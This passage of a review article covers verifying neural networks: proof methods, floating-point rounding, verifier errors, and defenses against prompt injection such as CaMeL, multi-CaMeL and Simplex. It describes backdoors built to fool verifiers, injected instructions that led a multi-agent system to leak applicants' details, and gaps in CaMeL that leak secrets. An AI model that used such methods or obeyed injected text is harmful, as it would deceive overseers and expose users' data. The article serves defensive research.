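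One of the earlier explanations couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The new one guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100, and the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The time saved should grow with the number of rearrangements, because the new proof's time rises with the square of that number, while the time to check every pair rises with the cube. With six objects, there are six times as many rearrangements, so a network with the same number of units would take 36 times as long to verify with the new proof, but 216 times as long by checking every pair.

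About half the networks got a guarantee of 0% even under the new explanation. The researchers examined the networks' internals and found that the explanation did not fit 45 of the 100. However, a guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, since the proof may have produced a lower guarantee than necessary.

Listing a component's output for every input does not count as an explanation in this sense. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this objection to an earlier account of networks that do arithmetic with remainders. According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, the paper instead treats the component as approximating an integral, which allows the error to be bounded in time proportional to the size of the problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score any explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

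### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that if the noise usually cancels, a researcher could get around the obstacle by assuming that it does unless there is evidence of a pattern. The result is a *heuristic explanation*, which supports an estimate of what a network does but not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimates its main project. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent events coincide, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without that knowledge, it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see the disaster once. The danger is that the assumption of independence may be wrong. If the three events always occur together, the true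 probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

The same reasoning applies to a network's units. Let a unit compute ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent and follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3x + 4y then follows a bell curve with standard deviation 5, so the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. Estimating this average to within 1% would take about 21,000 random samples. In later layers, the units' inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also has to keep track of corrections.

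Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for fully connected networks with random parameters. The networks they studied most closely had four hidden layers of 256 units and about 328,000 parameters. For the same computation, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. For rare events, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using computation equivalent to 5,695 samples.

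These networks had not learned anything, so the method had to handle only noise. The compact proofs, by contrast, rely on what a network has learned and handle noise poorly. A trained network contains both learned structure and noise, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues leave separating them to future work. Even if someone solves that problem, an estimate provides less assurance than a proof, particularly against a supplier who could deliberately build in a correlation that the estimate assumes is absent.

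### The length of the shortest explanation

The networks that read four numbers all have the same number of parameters and the same one-line specification, but proving a guarantee for one of them can take from 2²¹ to 2⁴⁷ operations, depending on how strong the guarantee is and how much of the mechanism the proof uses. The size of the specification can't explain this difference, though it seemed to be the main influence on proof effort in software. The relevant complexity may instead be the length of the shortest explanation that can support the guarantee.

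This would fit the results on verifiers and certified training. A complete verifier's list of cases is also an explanation, though it is sometimes exponentially long. Certified training produces networks whose robustness has a short explanation.

It would also change what Schneier's claim means. You can check a network on every input without understanding it, but for lists of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues could prove something useful only by using facts about how the network works. An explanation of a network doesn't have to make sense to a person, though. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as big as the networks and just as unreadable, and hopes to find algorithms that can use them anyway.

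In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* proposed testing whether an explanation is complete by counting, in bits, the coincidences it relies on or leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to pass or fail counts as one bit. For a network with ten parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers, the total was about 40 bits, of which 22 came from two pairs of coefficients that matched to within one part in 2,048. An explanation is complete if its total is no greater than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training used to produce the network. An explanation that goes through every linear piece of a deep network would fail this test because there are far too many pieces.

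The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of the network's 16 hidden units do, but most of the others have denser connections, and it could not use what it had learned to estimate the accuracy as well as sampling would. Matching sampling is a stricter standard than the one used for compact proofs, which is partly why compact proofs have been produced for larger networks.

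Nobody knows how to measure the length of the shortest adequate explanation of a large language model. Any explanation researchers find sets an upper limit on that length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't show that none exists. The vacuous guarantee for the 33-million-parameter model could therefore mean that the model has no short explanation, or only that researchers did not find one using crosscoders.

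## From a certified network to a system in use

A certificate is a statement about a mathematical function. In practice, that function runs on a computer that rounds its results, usually inside a larger system with sensors, documents and other software. A correct proof about the function may not cover what the computer or the larger system does.

### Rounding

Computers run networks in *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Sums are therefore rounded, so the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a unit adds up 512 ones, adds 16,777,216, then subtracts 16,777,216. The answer is 512. If it starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones one at a time before subtracting, rounding discards each 1 and the answer is 0. The order in a real network can change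 with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this one to build backdoors that respond to the computer instead of the input. They gave an MNIST classifier extra units that detect the precision or the order of addition and switch the network to wrong answers. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time. The researchers ran ten verifier set-ups on four kinds of backdoor. Every set-up missed at least two kinds, and six missed three.

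Szász and colleagues also proved that a verifier can round its own bounds correctly and still miss an output that the running network produces. In the example with 512 ones, a verifier that adds in the first order gets a bound of exactly 512, which excludes 0. A verifier can avoid this by using the same order and precision as the computer that will run the network, but its proof then applies only to that configuration. In the researchers' tests, the hardest backdoor to detect did not activate on any computer, but others that the verifiers missed did activate.

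Rounding is much less dangerous in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a Lipschitz certifier that other researchers had formally verified assuming exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, a search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. An attack on certified test images at the usual radii found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and canceling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. On a computer, subtracting one huge number from another leaves rounding errors about a million times as large as before. The network stayed 98% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network with a similar alteration, it refuted 7.9% of the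 certificates. The danger comes mainly from a supplier who wants to deceive the verifier, as with the hidden logic puzzles in the section on complexity theory.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

Murray's solution is to demand a larger margin. The original certifier requires the margin to exceed L × r, where r is the radius and L limits how fast the margin can change. The new one requires

margin > L × r + E,

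where E bounds the effect of rounding at every input within the radius. Wider networks add up more numbers, so E grows with width. On a particle physics task, widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss of certificates from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. A second run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic, to measure the actual rounding errors, recovered 77–83% of this loss and left at most 1.4 points.

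The task mattered more than the width. A CIFAR-10 network lost 27.2 points, while a network with the same architecture lost 1.16 points on handwritten characters. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, which is up to 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the characters.

The number format mattered most. Allowing for rounding eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but all of them in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a concern because chip makers are moving toward shorter formats. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, list 16-bit and 8-bit formats from Google, Nvidia, ARM and Intel.

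Manino and colleagues studied a more direct approach, which is to write the network as a C program and give it to a general software verifier. These verifiers can model rounding exactly. For example, they can detect that the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which should never fall as x rises, falls slightly just above x = 15 in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers ran eight verifiers on 912 tasks with known answers, involving networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned correct answers on 11% of the tasks, incorrect answers on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. They solved 42% of the tasks about single layers but under 10% in every category of whole networks.

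Bit-exact verification is therefore much further from useful scale than the verification of idealized networks, and it has improved unevenly. One tool, ESBMC, gave 295 wrong verdicts on these tasks before the group published an early version of the benchmark, and none the year after. ESBMC's 2025 version gave ten wrong verdicts. The 2026 version eliminated these, but the number of tasks solved fell from 231 to 114.

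### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is itself a trusted component, and often a complicated one. The verification competition penalizes tools for incorrect results, which include false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. In 2025, the organizers found that, because of rounding, a counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once allowing no numerical error and once allowing an error of up to one millionth.

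| Tool | Incorrect, 2025, exact | Incorrect, 2025, with tolerance | Incorrect, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

SobolBox infers from samples that a property holds, so some false proofs are expected. But 382 of its verdicts changed from right to wrong when the tolerance changed by a millionth, which shows that many counterexamples lie almost exactly on the boundary. Some of the verdicts newly counted as errors in the middle column may be correct proofs, because relaxing a property slightly can make a true statement false. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but cannot refute another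 tool's proof.

Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, the verifier built with Claude Code, had no incorrect results. That is encouraging, but a false proof normally counts as an error only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. To catch more false proofs, the α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a set of networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find.

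### Writing down the property

Even a perfect verifier proves only the property someone wrote down. A radius around an image is easy to write down, and engineers can state many requirements for machines, such as keeping a drone stable. Requirements for perception are harder to state. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels are possible photographs of a taxiway, so the benchmark's designers put an image generator in front of the controller. The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. A proof covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but it does not extend to real photographs that the generator cannot reproduce.

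The same problem is worse for language. safeNLP, the sentence-classifying benchmark described earlier, was meant to cover every way of asking the same question. Rephrasings were produced by changing characters and words and by having a language model rewrite whole sentences. Each rephrasing was represented by a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing all the lists was drawn. The box has a lowest and a highest value in each dimension, so at most 60 rephrasings determine its shape, although it has about a billion corners. Parts of the box may correspond to sentences with a different meaning or to no sentence at all.

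The properties also require only that every point in the box receive the "positive" label, which means, for instance, that the user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A classifier that labeled every sentence positive would pass all 1,080 tests, like the network in the first section that labels every picture "cat". α,β-CROWN solved each test within 20 seconds, so choosing what to prove is much harder for this benchmark than finding the proof.

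"Gives no harmful advice" is harder still, because harm depends on more than the text. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else who types the same question, so no condition on the model's input and output can distinguish the two cases.

### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model becomes an *agent* when it can call tools, which are programs that perform tasks such as searching the web, reading email or making payments. Most software treats a document as data and carries out instructions written in it only if the software has a flaw. An agent's model, however, receives the user's request and the contents of documents as one stream of text. It learns from training which parts to obey, but nothing in its architecture enforces the distinction. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the agent will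 read.

Each web page, email and tool result therefore counts as an entry point when measuring attack surface. If the model obeys an instruction in one of them, whoever wrote it can use all the powers the user gave the agent. The number of routes from outside text to an action can grow quickly. An agent with ten tools that bring in outside text and five that can change something in the world has 50 such routes, and one more tool that can act adds ten.

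*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work on groups of cooperating agents, using five language models. 12.9% of the attacks succeeded against systems that weren't specially designed to stop them. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 94% chance of at least one success. Developers can filter incoming text, mark it as untrusted, or train models to ignore injected instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that these defenses generally rely on learned behavior, so they give no hard guarantee.

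### A simple controller in reserve

If engineers can't prove a property of the network, they may still be able to prove it of the system around it. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control systems, pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A small decision module lets the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still keep the system safe afterward, and otherwise switches to the simple one.

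Suppose a neural network drives a vehicle toward a stationary obstacle at 20 meters per second. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared and brake at 5, and the decision module checks the distance every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. By then the vehicle has covered 2.0 meters and reached 20.2 meters per second, and it needs another 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.8 meters to stop. So the decision module can leave the network in control while the obstacle is at least 42.8 meters away, and must brake if it is closer.

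The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, however large the network is, and covers every possible network, including one that an attacker has designed. The drawback is that the module is cautious and will brake in some situations that a good network could have handled safely.

The argument also depends on a reliable distance measurement. If a second neural network estimates the distance from a camera, that network becomes part of the trusted component, and somebody has to verify it or find a better sensor. Verifiers can also help by proving stability throughout a region of states, as the drone benchmark described earlier requires. A decision module could use such a region to decide when to switch.

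### Evidence for aircraft

Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval for safety-critical software. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, developers trace code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise the code, partly to rule out unintended functions. These checks reveal little about a neural network, because a single test image can run every line of the loop that multiplies inputs by weights, and no requirement corresponds to a particular weight.

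EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out an alternative called learning assurance in guidance it published in 2024. It relies on evidence about the data, the training and the finished network rather than a single proof. Developers are to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and show that the trained network performs well and is stable within them. Formal methods are one possible source of evidence. The guidance is not binding law, and it covers systems that assist or work with people, using networks that stop learning before they enter service.

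The Collins Aerospace benchmark, in which networks estimate how long aircraft parts will last, illustrates the formal part. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of specification for it. Small changes to between 2 and 16 sensor readings must not change the estimate much. Shifting readings in one direction must move the estimate in the expected direction. If the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a suitable range. Engineers can write these rules because they know how worn parts behave. The networks would mainly help schedule maintenance, although Collins suggests they could also inform pilots during flight.

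### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Agent designers can also put the guarantee outside the network. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The patterns achieve this by limiting the tasks an agent can do.

CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-known example. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in code. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague:

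1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and sends the result to the colleague.
2. The interpreter runs the program. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a policy.

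An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never sees it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The policies guard against an attacker who leaves the steps alone but changes a value, such as the address to which the agent sends private information. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, the design treats the language model as a black box, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's size.

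The interpreter does have to be correct. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. A program can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold by leaving a variable unchanged. The second gap is a retry loop outside the tracked code. Each run can reveal whether the policy blocked it, and 30 such yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number among a billion.

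CaMeL also makes agents less useful. Garby and colleagues found that switching on its policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. They built a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that untrusted data can influence trusted results only through an explicit command, which reviewers can look for, or by affecting whether the program finishes. The proofs cover the interpreter that runs the agent. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Those two attacks don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because a program can follow the rules and still accept a harmful value through the explicit command.

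The designers of an agent must also decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantee depends on individually written tool policies being correct and complete. An agent with 50 tools may need 50 policies, so a more complex system needs a longer specification. In the software proofs described earlier, proof effort grew with the length of the specification.

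### When agents call other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a system of agents is secure if each agent uses CaMeL. They built one with a coordinating agent, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. The first two agents treated instructions hidden in the database as data and did not follow them. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. The system failed even though CaMeL's guarantee held for each agent. The researchers showed that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and a source of untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity. The failure clearly illustrates Schneier's observation that security often fails where two modules meet.

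Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. On their benchmark, it reduced the success rate of attacks to 0.0%, from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL in each agent. This small difference matters because at 0.2%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. With the new design, the agents also completed fewer tasks. The loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones, so here a more complex network makes a guarantee more practical to use.

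### Failures outside the guarantee

Simplex and CaMeL both follow the advice of Anderson's panel. The network can be any size, because the proof concerns a small mechanism that limits what the network can do. But the mechanism can only prevent failures that it can recognize.

CaMeL can stop a document from making an agent send money, but the document can still make a summary false, and a user who believes the summary may send the money personally. CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model's plan is sound. If that model misunderstands the request, or contains a backdoor that certain words in the request activate, the interpreter will carry out the bad plan unless a policy forbids one of its steps. CaMeL does not defend against a malicious user either, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted.

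Simplex needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its simple controller must be able to fly the plane and perhaps land it. For a chatbot, the obvious fallback is to refuse to answer. Knowing when to refuse is harder, because a decision module would have to recognize harmful advice, and nobody can yet write a short, checkable rule for that. Developers can use another language model as the judge, but then the component they have to trust is itself a large neural network.
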